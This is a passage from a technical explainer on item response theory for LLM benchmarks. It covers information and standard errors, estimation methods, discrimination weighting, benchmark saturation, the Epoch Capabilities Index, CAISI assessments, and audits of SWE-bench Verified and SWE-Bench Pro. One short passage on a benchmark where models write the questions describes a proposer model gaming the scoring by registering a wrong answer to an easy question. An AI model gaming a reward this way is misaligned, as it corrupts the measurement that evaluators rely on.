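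The 4PL adds a ceiling, d, below one:

P = c + (d − c)/(1 + exp(−a(θ − b))).

*Lost in Benchmarks?* calls the ceiling "feasibility" and links low values to vague or overly broad questions that even a strong model cannot answer reliably. A grader that rejects one correct answer in ten would also lower the ceiling, to d = 0.9.

The table gives the chance of a pass for an item with b = 0.

| Model | Item values | θ = −2 | θ = 0 | θ = 2 |
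|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1PL | a fixed at 1 | 12% | 50% | 88% |
| 2PL | a = 2 | 2% | 50% | 98% |
| 3PL | a = 2, c = 0.25 | 26% | 63% | 99% |
| 4PL | a = 2, c = 0.25, d = 0.9 | 26% | 58% | 89% |

### Information and the standard error of ability

How much does one answer tell an evaluator about θ? Let x be 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. The log-likelihood, which measures how well a value of θ fits the answer, is

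x ln P + (1 − x) ln(1 − P).

Its slope with respect to θ is (x − P) × P′/(P(1 − P)), where P′ is the steepness of the item's curve. Fisher information is the variance of this slope. Since x has a variance of P(1 − P), the information is

I(θ) = P′²/(P(1 − P)).

In the 2PL, P′ = aP(1 − P), and the expression simplifies to

I(θ) = a²P(1 − P).

An item's information is largest at θ = b, where P is one half and the information is 0.25a². *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) describes the effect of discrimination as quadratic, which holds only at θ = b because P depends on a everywhere else. Doubling a quadruples the information at θ = b, but two logits away, doubling a from 1 to 2 lowers the information from 0.105 to 0.071 because the steeper curve has already flattened out. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) likewise finds that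 discrimination matters most for items whose difficulty is close to the model's ability.

If answers are independent given ability, information adds up over items, and the standard error of the estimated ability is

SE(θ) ≈ 1/√(ΣI(θ)).

A hundred items with a = 1 and difficulties equal to the model's ability provide 100 × 0.25 = 25 units of information and a standard error of 0.20 logits. The difference between two models near that level has a standard error of 0.28, so it has to reach about 0.55 logits to be significant. On these items, that is a gap of 14 percentage points, the same as under the ordinary formula for two separately tested models that score about 50%, so IRT adds no precision when all the items are alike.

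Guessing costs a lot of information. At θ = b, a floor of c lowers the steepness from 0.25a to 0.25a(1 − c) and raises the chance of a pass to (1 + c)/2. Putting both into the general formula gives

I(b) = 0.25a² × (1 − c)/(1 + c).

For a four-option item with a guessing rate of c = 0.25, the information at θ = b falls from 0.25a² to 0.15a². A test made of such items needs two thirds more of them to reach the same standard error. With ten options, the information is about 0.20a². Guessing also moves the ability at which the item is most informative slightly above b, because a pass by a more able model is less likely to be a guess. Adding a ceiling of 0.9 to the four-option item lowers its information at θ = b to 0.11a².

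### Estimating abilities and item values together

Evaluators estimate both the abilities and the item values from the response matrix. The likelihood is the product of P for every pass in the matrix and 1 − P for every failure. The most direct method, joint maximum likelihood, adjusts all the values to make this product as large as possible. In the Rasch model, it raises a model's θ if the model has passed more items than predicted, and lowers an item's b if more models have passed it than predicted. The method gives biased item values when there are few items, though Truong and Koyejo consider the bias small above about 100 items. It also gives no finite θ for a model with a perfect score, because the likelihood keeps rising as θ increases.

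Marginal maximum likelihood fits the item parameters before estimating each AI model's ability. It assumes that abilities follow a distribution, usually a normal one, and averages the likelihood over it. The usual procedure alternates between two steps until the parameters settle. The first step uses the current parameters to calculate how plausible each ability on a grid is for each AI model. The second step updates the parameters, which for the Rasch model means adjusting each item's difficulty until the expected number of passes matches the actual number.

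Markov chain sampling is a Bayesian method. The evaluator chooses priors, such as normal distributions for abilities and difficulties and a distribution of positive values for discrimination. In one common version, the sampler starts from a plausible set of values and proposes a small random change. It accepts the change if the new set is more probable given the data and the priors. If the new set is less probable, say half as probable, it accepts the change half of the time. After thousands of steps, the sets it has visited show which values are plausible and how uncertain the estimates are. The priors keep the ability estimate finite even for a model with a perfect score.

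Sampling can be slow on a large matrix. Variational inference is much faster. It approximates the distribution of the unknowns with a simpler one, such as a separate normal curve for each unknown, and adjusts the centres and widths to fit as closely as possible. However, separate curves ignore how the unknowns depend on each other and often understate the uncertainty. *FoundationalASSIST* used py-irt, a program built on variational inference, to analyse 1.7 million answers to 2,548 problems.

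AI evaluations rarely have as many test takers as large human tests. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) warns that item values fitted on tens or hundreds of models can therefore be much less precise. Part of its remedy is to use the probability a model assigns to the correct option, which human tests rarely provide. This probability distinguishes a model that assigns the right answer 51% from one that assigns it 99%, although both are marked correct.

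Even unlimited data would not determine the scale for ability and difficulty. Adding 5 to every ability and every difficulty leaves each θ − b, and therefore every prediction, unchanged. In the 2PL, predictions also stay the same if all abilities and difficulties are doubled and every discrimination is halved. For example, θ = 1.2, b = 0.2 and a = 1.5 give the same prediction as θ = 2.4, b = 0.4 and a = 0.75. Evaluators therefore fix the scale by convention, often by setting the mean ability to 0 and the standard deviation to 1. An ability of 0 then means average among the models in that fit. If stronger models join the pool, an old model's θ can fall even though its answers are the same. Two fits can be compared only if they share some items or models.

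### Equal accuracy, unequal ability

In the 2PL likelihood, θ and a model's answers appear together only in the term exp(θΣax). The estimate of θ therefore depends on the weighted sum Σax instead of the number of passes, and each pass counts in proportion to the item's discrimination, a.

In a hypothetical benchmark of 100 items, every item has difficulty b = 0. Fifty items have high discrimination (a = 2) and fifty have low discrimination (a = 0.5). Models E and F both score 60%.

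| | Sharp items passed | Blunt items passed | Accuracy | Weighted sum | Rasch ability | 2PL ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model E | 35 | 25 | 60% | 82.5 | 0.41 | 0.39 |
| Model F | 25 | 35 | 60% | 67.5 | 0.41 | 0.09 |

The maximum likelihood estimate of ability is the value of θ at which the expected weighted sum equals the observed weighted sum. For E, this value solves 100/(1 + exp(−2θ)) + 25/(1 + exp(−0.5θ)) = 82.5. The Rasch column uses a = 1 for every item, so models with equal accuracy get equal ability estimates.

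The 2PL puts E 0.30 logits ahead of F, but this gap is about 1.5 standard errors and not significant. F's results also fit the 2PL badly. A model with an ability of 0.09 should pass about 26 of the blunt items, but F passed 35. Chance would produce an excess that large less than 1% of the time. F may be good at something that only the blunt items test.

### Is it fair to weight items by discrimination?

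Truong and Koyejo describe a long-running disagreement among psychometricians about items that discriminate unequally. Followers of Rasch treat his model as a requirement that a test must meet. They argue that items with different discriminations don't measure the same thing, so a designer should remove items that don't fit and score the test by the number of items passed. They also object that 2PL curves cross. A less discriminating item can be easier than a more discriminating one for weak AI models but harder for strong ones, so which item is harder depends on the AI model. Other IRT researchers answer that a model should describe the data, that real items never discriminate equally, and that removing the ones that don't fit wastes information. Truong and Koyejo would use the Rasch model where it fits well enough and a more complex one where it doesn't.

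Weighting affects precision. In the example above, the weighted sum provides about 53 units of information for a model at θ = 0, and a plain count of passes about 39. If the weights are right, ignoring them loses about as much information as dropping a quarter of the items.

An item gets a high discrimination when the models that pass it also tend to pass the other items, so scores weighted by discrimination depend on which models the evaluators happened to test. If 40 of the 60 models in a pool are variants of one base model, the weights will largely reflect what separates those variants from each other and from the rest. A question that only an unrelated model can answer may get a low weight, and the weighted score would then reward agreement with the pool. Human testing faces this problem too, but its samples usually come from a defined population, whereas Truong and Koyejo note that the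 population of AI models is whatever researchers choose to evaluate.

*Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) fitted the 2PL model separately to each language version of the MGSM mathematics problems. The discrimination values had an average correlation of only 0.10 between languages, and the paper concludes that they reflect the surface wording of the items. If so, values fitted in English would have little to do with mathematics. But very noisy estimates would also produce a low correlation, so the result shows that the values do not carry over between languages without establishing why.

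Jiang and colleagues recalculated simple item statistics for 1,000 MMLU-Pro items and 122 models, resampling the models and leaving out one developer at a time. Difficulty and discrimination stayed fairly stable, so it is unlikely that any single developer's models determined them. This check cannot detect a tendency shared by models from many developers.

Some models habitually favour one answer. *Diagnosing Model—Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1,348 models on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks. On its navigation problems, the models' results split the items into two groups, the 145 whose answer is "No" and the 105 whose answer is "Yes". When results on different items are correlated because of an answering habit, an item's high discrimination may partly measure that habit.

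Plain averages are not neutral either, since they give an item with a wrong answer key as much weight as a good one. The choice between plain and weighted averages should depend on what the score is for. Estimating what share of similar tasks a model will complete requires the plain average, because a task that separates models poorly is no less useful. Weighting makes sense for estimating a single underlying ability, when the pool is large and varied and the weights stay similar in other samples. An evaluator can easily publish both rankings. If two models change places between the rankings, or tie in only one, as E and F do, the items responsible are worth checking.

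### When the assumptions fail

All four IRT models assume that a single ability accounts for the results. If a benchmark mixes two skills, θ becomes a blend of them, weighted by how many items test each skill and how sharply those items discriminate. Luo and colleagues give the example of two AI models that score 64.97% and 64.85% on BIG-Bench Hard. One is better at ordering adjectives and the other at logical deduction with three objects, a difference that a single θ hides. Mixed skills also make item checks less reliable, because a valid item can correlate negatively with the others if the AI models that are good at one skill tend to be bad at the other.

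A high correlation between two benchmarks' scores does not show that a single ability explains both. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) took pairs of benchmarks and compared how well one shared ability and two separate ones predicted held-out results. The test mostly agreed with the correlations between scores, but for three pairs with highly correlated scores, separate abilities explained the item-level results better than the correlations suggested. Evaluators can use a multidimensional model, which gives each AI model several abilities. Luo and colleagues instead place AI models and items on a map and lower the predicted chance of a pass as the distance between them grows. With either approach, evaluators who want a single ranking must decide which parts of performance should count.

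The IRT models also assume local independence, which means that once ability is known, the result on one item doesn't help predict the result on another. Questions about the same passage usually violate this. Suppose the 100 items in the earlier example are really 50 items that each appear twice, and every model gives the same answer both times. The formula still gives 25 units of information and a standard error of 0.20, but the true figures are 12.5 and 0.28. Because duplicates predict each other perfectly, the 2PL may also give them high discriminations and let them dominate the scale. The rows of the matrix can be dependent too. Truong and colleagues note that many LLMs share training data and designs, so 80 of them may provide much less evidence about an item than 80 unrelated test takers would.

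Item response theory assumes that an item has the same parameters for every model. Contamination breaks this assumption because the item becomes easier for a model that has seen the answer, and the extra passes raise that model's estimated ability. Interactive tasks may break it as well. Stanford AIMS Lab points out that the difficulty of a web-browsing episode depends on what the model did earlier in it, so two agents that start the same task can end up facing different problems. A standard check for the Rasch model is to estimate the difficulties separately from the high-scoring and the low-scoring models. The two sets should agree apart from sampling error, and an item that is relatively much harder for one group than for the other does not have a single difficulty.

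## Why difficulty limits what a benchmark can tell apart

An item is most informative about models whose ability is close to its difficulty, so whoever builds a benchmark has to decide which models it should separate well.

### The trade-off with a hundred items

Suppose a designer has 100 items, each with a discrimination of 1 (a = 1). The items could all be equally hard (b = 0), or their difficulties could be spread evenly from −3 to 3. The table gives the standard error of ability, in logits, for both designs, and for the same designs with more discriminating items (a = 2).

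| Discrimination | Difficulties | θ = 0 | θ = 1.5 | θ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | All at 0 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.47 |
| 1 | From −3 to 3 | 0.26 | 0.27 | 0.35 |
| 2 | All at 0 | 0.10 | 0.24 | 1.0 |
| 2 | From −3 to 3 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.24 |

With a = 1, the equal-difficulty test is the more precise of the two for models within about 1.7 logits of zero. With a = 2, that range shrinks to 1.2 logits, and precision falls much faster outside it. To measure a model at θ = 3 as precisely as one at θ = 0, the equal-difficulty test would need about 5.5 times as many items if a = 1, and about 100 times as many if a = 2. The standard error of 1.0 at θ = 3 with a = 2 also understates the uncertainty, because such a model passes all 100 items 78% of the time, and a perfect score gives no finite estimate of ability.

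The trade-off is unavoidable because, in the 2PL, the area under an item's information curve equals its discrimination, a. Changing the difficulty moves the curve along the ability scale without changing its area. Doubling the discrimination doubles the area, but makes the peak four times as high and the curve half as wide. If n items cover a range of R logits evenly, the standard error in the middle of the range is roughly √(R/(na)), so covering twice the range with the same precision takes twice as many items.

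Scores near the ceiling can look more precise even though they separate models less well. On the test with a = 1 and equal difficulties, an extra half logit of ability raises a score from 50% to 62% in the middle of the range, but only from 95.3% to 97.1% near the top. The gap between the models shrinks by a factor of about 7, while the standard error of the score shrinks by a factor of only 2.4, from 5.0 points to 2.1.

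### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The same reasoning applies to whole benchmarks. The research group Epoch AI publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number per model. Its formula, given in Epoch AI's *Methodology*, is

expected score = σ(α(C − D)).

Here σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)) is the S-shaped function from the Rasch model, not a standard deviation. C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is its slope. The formula is the 2PL model applied to a whole benchmark instead of a single item, so a model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%.

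Epoch AI compares two benchmarks that both have a difficulty of 145.4. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, has a slope of 0.08, and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, has a slope of 0.21. As ECI increases from 140 to 150, the expected score rises from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI. But WeirdML's shallower curve covers a wider range of ECI, with the expected score rising from 20% to 80% over about 35 points, compared with about 13 on ARC-AGI.

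Two benchmarks can be placed on one scale if some models have been tested on both. As an invented example, suppose an old, easy benchmark and a new, hard one both have a slope of 0.1, and one model scores 73% on the easy one and 27% on the hard one. By the formula, that model is 10 ECI points above the easy benchmark's difficulty and 10 below the hard one's, so the two difficulties are 20 ECI points apart. An old model that scored 50% on the easy benchmark is then 20 ECI points behind a new model that scored 50% on the hard one, although they share no test. This estimate is more sensitive to small changes in the shared model's score when that score is close to 100%. One more percentage point on the easy benchmark would change the estimated distance by 0.5 ECI points if the model scored 73%, and by 4 if it scored 97%.

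Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together with Bayesian sampling. It fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Every other model gets a 90% credible interval for its position relative to these two, which have no intervals of their own. A model gets an ECI only if at least four of its scores, adjusted to a common scale, lie between 10% and 90%, because scores outside that range provide little information about its capability.

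Because the index gives each model a single ability score, a specialised model can get a low ECI despite being excellent in its field, and a developer can raise a model's ECI by tuning it for popular benchmarks. Old values can also shift when Epoch AI adds new results.

### How precisely one score locates a model

An evaluator estimates a model's capability by finding the point on the curve that matches its score. The uncertainty in that estimate is the noise in the score divided by the slope of the curve at that point. The slope is αμ(1 − μ), where μ is the expected score. The benchmark's sensitivity curve shows this uncertainty at each level of capability. It is lowest where the expected score is 50% and rises towards both ends.

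How fast the uncertainty rises depends on the assumed noise. If the noise is the same size at every score, a score of 95% locates a model 0.25/0.0475 = 5.3 times less precisely than a score of 50%. A benchmark that measures a model's index to within ±0.75 at 50% would then measure it only to within about ±4 at 95%. But pass-or-fail scores vary less near 0% and 100%, in proportion to √(μ(1 − μ)), and Epoch AI builds this into its index. The ratio is then √5.3, or about 2.3, and the uncertainty grows only from ±0.75 to ±1.7. The figure of 5.3 therefore probably exaggerates the loss of precision near the ceiling.

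The next table applies Epoch AI's noise formula to its two example benchmarks, using an illustrative noise of 5 points for both at a score of 50%.

| ECI points above the difficulty | ARC-AGI score | Uncertainty in ECI | WeirdML score | Uncertainty in ECI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | ±1.0 | 50% | ±2.5 |
| 10 | 89% | ±1.5 | 69% | ±2.7 |
| 20 | 99% | ±3.9 | 83% | ±3.3 |
| 30 | 99.8% | ±11 | 92% | ±4.5 |

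The steep benchmark is the better instrument within about 18 points of its difficulty, and the shallow one is better beyond that.

A benchmark's overall curve can have a shallow slope because its items discriminate poorly, or because they discriminate well but differ widely in difficulty. The 100 items with a = 2 and difficulties from −3 to 3 produce a curve with a central slope of only 0.66. A hundred items with a = 0.66 and b = 0 produce the same central slope, but their standard error is 0.30, compared with 0.17 for the first set. You therefore can't tell how precise a benchmark is from its slope alone, which is one reason Epoch AI estimates each benchmark's noise separately.

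### Saturated tests in government evaluations

CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation at NIST, fits its scale to results on individual tasks instead of whole benchmarks. Its evaluation of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro, released in May 2026, applied the one-parameter (Rasch) model, chosen for its simplicity and predictive performance, to results from 35 models on 16 benchmarks. CAISI gave equal weight to each of five subject areas and to each benchmark within an area. It then converted the estimated abilities to a scale on which a 400-point increase multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 ± 28 and GPT-5.4 mini scored 749 ± 46 (95% intervals). If the two errors are independent, the 51-point gap is just short of statistical significance. GPT-5.5 scored 1260 ± 28, clearly ahead of both.

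CAISI used the same method in July in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), which also has some of the clearest published examples of saturation. The table gives scores and standard errors on two mathematics tests; PortBench, where models translate programs into other programming languages; and CTF-Archive-Diamond, a set of hacking challenges.

| Benchmark | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
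|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | 98.6 ± 0.8 | 97.1 ± 1.2 | 100.0 ± 0.0 | 99.5 ± 0.5 |
| PUMaC 2024 | 95.5 ± 1.4 | 97.3 ± 1.1 | 96.4 ± 1.3 | 97.7 ± 1.0 |
| PortBench | 41.7 ± 4.5 | 60.7 ± 4.0 | 78.0 ± 2.6 | 80.1 ± 2.5 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | 39.3 ± 2.9 | 48.4 ± 3.0 | 70.5 ± 2.7 | 65.6 ± 2.8 |

The mathematics tests have the smallest standard errors but separate the models worst. GLM-5.2 is 1.5 points ahead of Opus 4.8 on OTIS-AIME, about one standard error of the difference. On PortBench it is 19 points behind, more than three standard errors. GPT-5.5 has a standard error of zero only because it answered all 30 problems correctly. A reader who saw only the mathematics scores could reasonably conclude that the four models were about equally capable.

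CAISI's overall scale also includes older benchmarks, such as MMLU-Pro and the hacking test Cybench. Weaker models score in the middle of the range on these, which lets CAISI place them on the same scale as the newest models.

### When almost every model fails

Under the 2PL, a benchmark that is too hard is as uninformative as one that is too easy. Published scores for FrontierCode, a benchmark from the coding-agent company Cognition, cover both cases. FrontierCode tests whether a project's maintainers would accept a model's code. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan et al., 2026) describes a first version with 150 tasks and separate scores for the hardest 100 and the hardest 50. Subtracting one set's results from another's gives approximate scores for each third of the benchmark, if each model used the same reasoning setting throughout.

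| | Easiest 50 | Middle 50 | Hardest 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 87% | 55% | 13% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 79% | 28% | 4% |
| Gap | 8 points | 27 points | 10 points |

The gap between the two models is about three times as wide on the middle third of tasks as on the easiest or hardest third. Lower-ranked models score almost the same on the hardest third. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 4.7% and Kimi K2.6 scored 3.8%, a difference of less than half a task.

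Guessing reduces precision more when items are too hard for a model than when they are too easy. On 100 four-option items with discrimination a = 1 and difficulty b = 0, guessing raises the standard error of the ability estimate from 0.47 to 0.55 for a model three logits above the difficulty. For a model three logits below, it raises the error from 0.47 to 1.33, because nearly all of that model's passes are luck. Without guessing, the noise in a score shrinks as the score approaches zero, but a model that fails all of 50 tasks could still have a true pass rate of almost 6%, by the usual 95% upper limit.

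### Are a few very hard problems enough?

Many agent benchmarks, such as Terminal-Bench, are small, and Wang suggests that people accept this because nobody can pass such tasks by guessing. The idea has some merit, since nobody would object to a sample size of one if a model solved an important open problem.

Wang replies that the same rarity makes such a test uninformative almost every time someone runs it. Suppose a strong model has a 20% chance of solving a problem and a weak one has a 0.1% chance. A success is 200 times as likely if the model is strong, but a failure is only about 1.25 times as likely if it is weak. Even the strong model fails four times out of five, and the evaluator then learns very little. If successes are common enough for an evaluator to count on them, each one distinguishes the models less sharply. Differences between models again depend partly on luck, so ordinary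 sample-size requirements apply.

If two models each score about 10% on 50 tasks, with one run per task, Wang's rule of thumb for disagreement implies that the smallest detectable difference between them is about 12 points. Opus 4.8's lead over GPT-5.5 on the hardest third of FrontierCode was smaller, at 7.1 points. Lu and colleagues ran each model five times, but this reduces only the prediction noise, which is the variation between a model's runs on the same task.

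Despite this argument, solving one open problem is still good evidence that a model can solve at least one problem of that kind. But to rank two models by that success, an evaluator also has to know that both attempted the problem with similar resources, and how many other problems each attempted and failed to solve.

Wang suggests solving this by getting more information from each item. Human examiners learn a lot from a few hard problems because they read the working, whereas most LLM benchmarks reduce hours of computation to a single pass or fail. FrontierCode partly does this by scoring each task against a weighted list of criteria. The task's author must also write four solutions of different quality to check that the scores spread out. However, a solution that breaks any essential requirement scores zero, so the scores lose most of this detail on the hardest tasks.

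### Items chosen because a model failed them

When a benchmark becomes too easy, keeping only the items that a current top model fails makes it harder but also biases it against that model.

Suppose models A and B each pass 400 of 500 items. Each passes 40 items that the other fails, and both fail another 60. If the designer keeps only the 100 items that A failed, A scores 0% and B scores 40%, although the two are equally good. McNemar's test would wrongly show a significant difference, with a p-value of about two in a trillion, because B wins all 40 items on which the models disagree. Keeping only the items that B failed would reverse the result.

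Running A again may remove some of the bias. If the two models have the same chance of passing each item and disagreed only through luck, A will also score about 40% on a fresh run. But if A reliably fails those 40 items and reliably passes 40 others that the designer removed, a fresh run won't reduce the bias. Keeping every item that either model failed is fair between A and B, but a third model of the same strength, whose results weren't used to select items, will usually beat both.

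A designer can avoid the problem by judging difficulty without the competing models, for instance by how long human experts need, or by excluding the model used for filtering from the ranking. Lu and colleagues don't explain how they decided which FrontierCode tasks were hardest. If they used the failures of particular models, those models' scores on the hardest third are too low. Wang also warns that when prediction noise is high, filtering of any kind needs more than a few results per item to distinguish a bad item from an unlucky result.

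Choosing among whole benchmarks can have a similar effect. On the benchmarks DeepSeek selected for its own report, V4 Pro was about level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were two months old. CAISI, which committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results, placed V4 Pro near GPT-5, which was eight months old. Selection may not explain the whole difference, because the two sets of benchmarks also test different skills.

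### How benchmarks wear out

SWE-bench Verified shows that a benchmark can stop separating top models while their scores are still well below 100%. OpenAI released it in 2024 and stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026, after the record had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task. The reviewers found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks, mostly tests that reject correct solutions. For example, one task's tests import a function by a name that the task description never mentions.

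That comes to 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the benchmark. If no model could pass them, the ceiling would be 83.6%, and a model at 80.9% would have passed 97% of the sound tasks. A lower ceiling makes the curve flatten at a lower score. At a score of 85%, for example, a curve with a ceiling of 100% is 2.7 times as steep as one with a ceiling of 90%.

But models can pass some faulty tasks if they have seen the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and on one of them its reasoning drew on release notes that describe the unstated requirement. OpenAI also had GPT-5 question three models from different developers, and each reproduced details of some tasks or their solutions. This is good evidence of contamination, but it does not show how many points any model gained or whether the ranking changed. The 59.4% figure also does not apply to the other 362 tasks. OpenAI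 chose the 138 audited tasks because o3 struggled with them, so the audit would have missed most tasks that accept wrong solutions. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, but that benchmark lost its usefulness even faster. The top score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports a second audit, in which an AI-assisted review judged 27.4% of the tasks broken and human engineers judged 34.1% broken. OpenAI then withdrew its recommendation. By the lower count, 72.6% of the tasks are sound, so a model that scores 80.3% must have passed broken tasks worth at least 7.7 percentage points. Some broken tasks have tests so incomplete that a partial solution passes.

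When models all score near the top of a benchmark, a harder version can restore the gaps between them. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) gives scores for six leading models on two versions of Terminal-Bench. All six scored between 88.3% and 92.8% on version 2.1, but their scores ranged from 20.3% to 57.9% on version 4. Five of the 15 pairs of models changed order, and Cognition's own SWE-2 fell from first place to fourth.

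The added difficulty cannot explain all of this. In Epoch AI's formula, raising a benchmark's difficulty lowers every model's score but does not change the gap between two models in logits. Here the gap between the best and worst models grew from about 0.5 logits to 1.7. The new tasks may discriminate better or require different skills, or faults and contamination may have compressed the old scores.

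Scores on FrontierCode spread out in its new version, even though the old version was nowhere near the ceiling. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) reports that six models scored between 47.0% and 54.6% on version 1.1, and between 23.9% and 45.5% on version 2.0. The new version draws on more repositories and has stricter grading, and its reference solutions change 89% more lines of code on average.

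A score near 50% therefore does not guarantee that a benchmark separates models well, because it can come from a mix of items every model passes and items every model fails. Version 1.1 may have had many items of both kinds, but only item-level results could show whether it did.

The best scores on version 2.0 are still well below the maximum, but the leaders are already close together. In Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2.1* (November 2026), Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest of the eight models compared, at 47.3%, and Gemini 4 Neon scored 46.2%. Opus 5.5 had scored 45.5% in Cognition's October results, so its score changed by 1.8 points, more than its 1.1-point lead over Gemini.

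### Letting the models write the items

Human designers have to keep replacing benchmarks as models improve, and they may eventually struggle to write questions that are hard enough. A design proposed in 2026 has the models write the questions instead. Each model takes a turn as proposer, writing a yes-or-no question and registering an answer. The other models then state how confident they are that the answer is yes. The proposer scores higher the further apart these confidences are. The other models score higher the closer their confidence is to the registered answer, under a scoring rule that rewards honest probabilities. The questions should get harder as the models improve, because the proposer gets no points for a question that is easy for every model.

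The design also discourages questions that nobody could answer. If a proposer asks whether a secret coin toss came up heads, sensible solvers all say 50%, so there is no spread in their answers to reward. The design is less successful against other tricks, such as joining questions together to magnify a trivial difference. If a strong model is 99% sure of each of ten true statements and a weak one is 90% sure, the strong model is 90% sure that all ten are true and the weak one is 35% sure. This might be a legitimate way to make a harder item, since getting all ten right takes more knowledge.

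A more serious problem is that nobody checks the registered answer, so a proposer can ask an easy question and register a wrong answer. Solvers who answer the question straightforwardly will then disagree with those who expect a trick, and the proposer collects the reward. The resulting ranking would partly measure how well models predict each other's false answers.

Proposers also have an incentive to separate the weakest models from the rest, since that is usually the easiest way to produce a wide spread. To get finer distinctions at the top, the organisers can draw the strongest models as solvers more often as the game goes on. The weaker models then get fewer questions, so their places in the ranking become less certain, which is the same trade-off that the designer of the 100-item test faced.

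## Scoring benchmarks against a trusted ranking

Long before LLM leaderboards existed, researchers in information retrieval, the study of search systems, were checking how reliably their tests ranked those systems. Each test item, called a topic, is a search request for which human assessors have marked the relevant documents. A typical test had 50 topics, and the researchers wanted to know whether 50 others would have favoured the same systems.

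### Swap rate and discriminative power

Voorhees and Buckley (2002), in *The Effect of Topic Set Size on Retrieval Experiment Error*, measured how often the higher-scoring of two search systems changes when the test topics change. They used results from TREC, a long-running series of search evaluations, and compared each pair of systems on two sets of topics with no topic in common. The swap rate is the share of these comparisons, over many pairs of systems and many random sets, in which a different system leads on each set. It falls as the gap between the systems' scores grows, so a researcher can look up how large a gap must be before a new set of topics would rarely reverse it.

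Fifty topics split into two separate sets of at most 25 each, so Voorhees and Buckley measured swap rates for sets up to that size and extrapolated to larger ones. The rates were higher than they had expected. With 50 topics, two systems had to differ by about 0.05 to 0.06 in mean average precision, an accuracy measure that runs from 0 to 1, to keep the swap rate near 5%.

If each set puts the better system ahead with probability p, the two sets disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), which is the swap rate. The running example of two models with a true gap of 1 point on 500 items had p = 75%, which gives a swap rate of 37.5%. The formula gives the same answer for p and 1 − p, so a swap rate of about 10% can mean either p = 95% or p = 5%. A test that nearly always favours the worse system therefore has the same low swap rate as a test that nearly always favours the better one.

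Advice on how many topics to use has varied. According to *A few good topics*, Spärck Jones and van Rijsbergen wrote in 1976 that fewer than 75 were of little use and that researchers sometimes needed 1,000. In 2000, Buckley and Voorhees considered 25 the minimum and 50 better. The number needed depends partly on how researchers score the results. Precision at 10, the share of relevant documents among the first ten, uses only a small part of each result list. *Evaluating Evaluation Measure Stability* (Buckley and Voorhees, 2000) advises anyone using it to have many more than 50 topics or to require a very large difference between systems' scores.

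In 2006, Tetsuya Sakai proposed a different measure, discriminative power, which is the share of system pairs whose difference is statistically significant. To compare a pair, the test shifts the topic-by-topic differences so that they average zero, resamples them many times, and counts how often chance alone produces a gap as large as the real one. In *Evaluating Information Retrieval Metrics Based on Bootstrap Hypothesis Tests*, Sakai (2007) calls the swap method "somewhat ad hoc" and uses the bootstrap results to estimate directly how large a difference has to be to reach significance.

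Sakai's later software, distributed by the Japanese evaluation project NTCIR, tests all pairs of systems together because testing many pairs separately produces false discoveries. It randomly shuffles each topic's scores among the systems and records the widest gap between any two systems' averages. After many shuffles, it counts two systems as different only if the gap between their actual averages is wider than the widest gap in 95% of the shuffles.

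### A reference ranking from human votes

Like the swap rate, discriminative power doesn't measure whether a metric ranks models in the right order. A metric that ranked chatbots by the length of their names would never swap a pair and would separate nearly all of them. To check the order, evaluators of chatbots have usually taken their reference ranking from Chatbot Arena, a website where people enter a prompt, see answers from two unnamed models, and vote for the one they prefer.

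Few people vote on any particular pair of models, so the site needs a way to combine votes on different pairs. It uses the Bradley–Terry model, published in 1952, which gives each model a strength, β:

P(A beats B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(β_A − β_B))).

This is the Rasch formula with an opponent's strength in place of an item's difficulty. A computer calculates the strengths that make the recorded votes most likely. If A wins 60% of votes against B, and B wins 60% against C, the odds are 1.5 to 1 each time. Multiplying these odds gives predicted odds of 2.25 to 1 for A against C, or 69% of votes, even if nobody has compared A with C.

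The prediction assumes that a single strength per model can account for the win rate in every pair. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 60% of the time, perhaps because voters ask the three pairs different kinds of question. The best fit then gives all three models the same strength and wrongly predicts 50% for every pair.

### Three measures for Arena-Hard

In *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024) built Arena-Hard-Auto, a cheap automatic test meant to reproduce the Chatbot Arena ranking. They started with 200,000 prompts from the site and had GPT-4-Turbo count how many of seven qualities each prompt had, such as specificity and a need for problem-solving. They then drew 500 prompts from the prompts and topics that scored well. A judge model compares each answer with one from a fixed baseline model, GPT-4-0314, and then repeats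 the comparison with the answers in the opposite order. A model's score is its win rate against the baseline.

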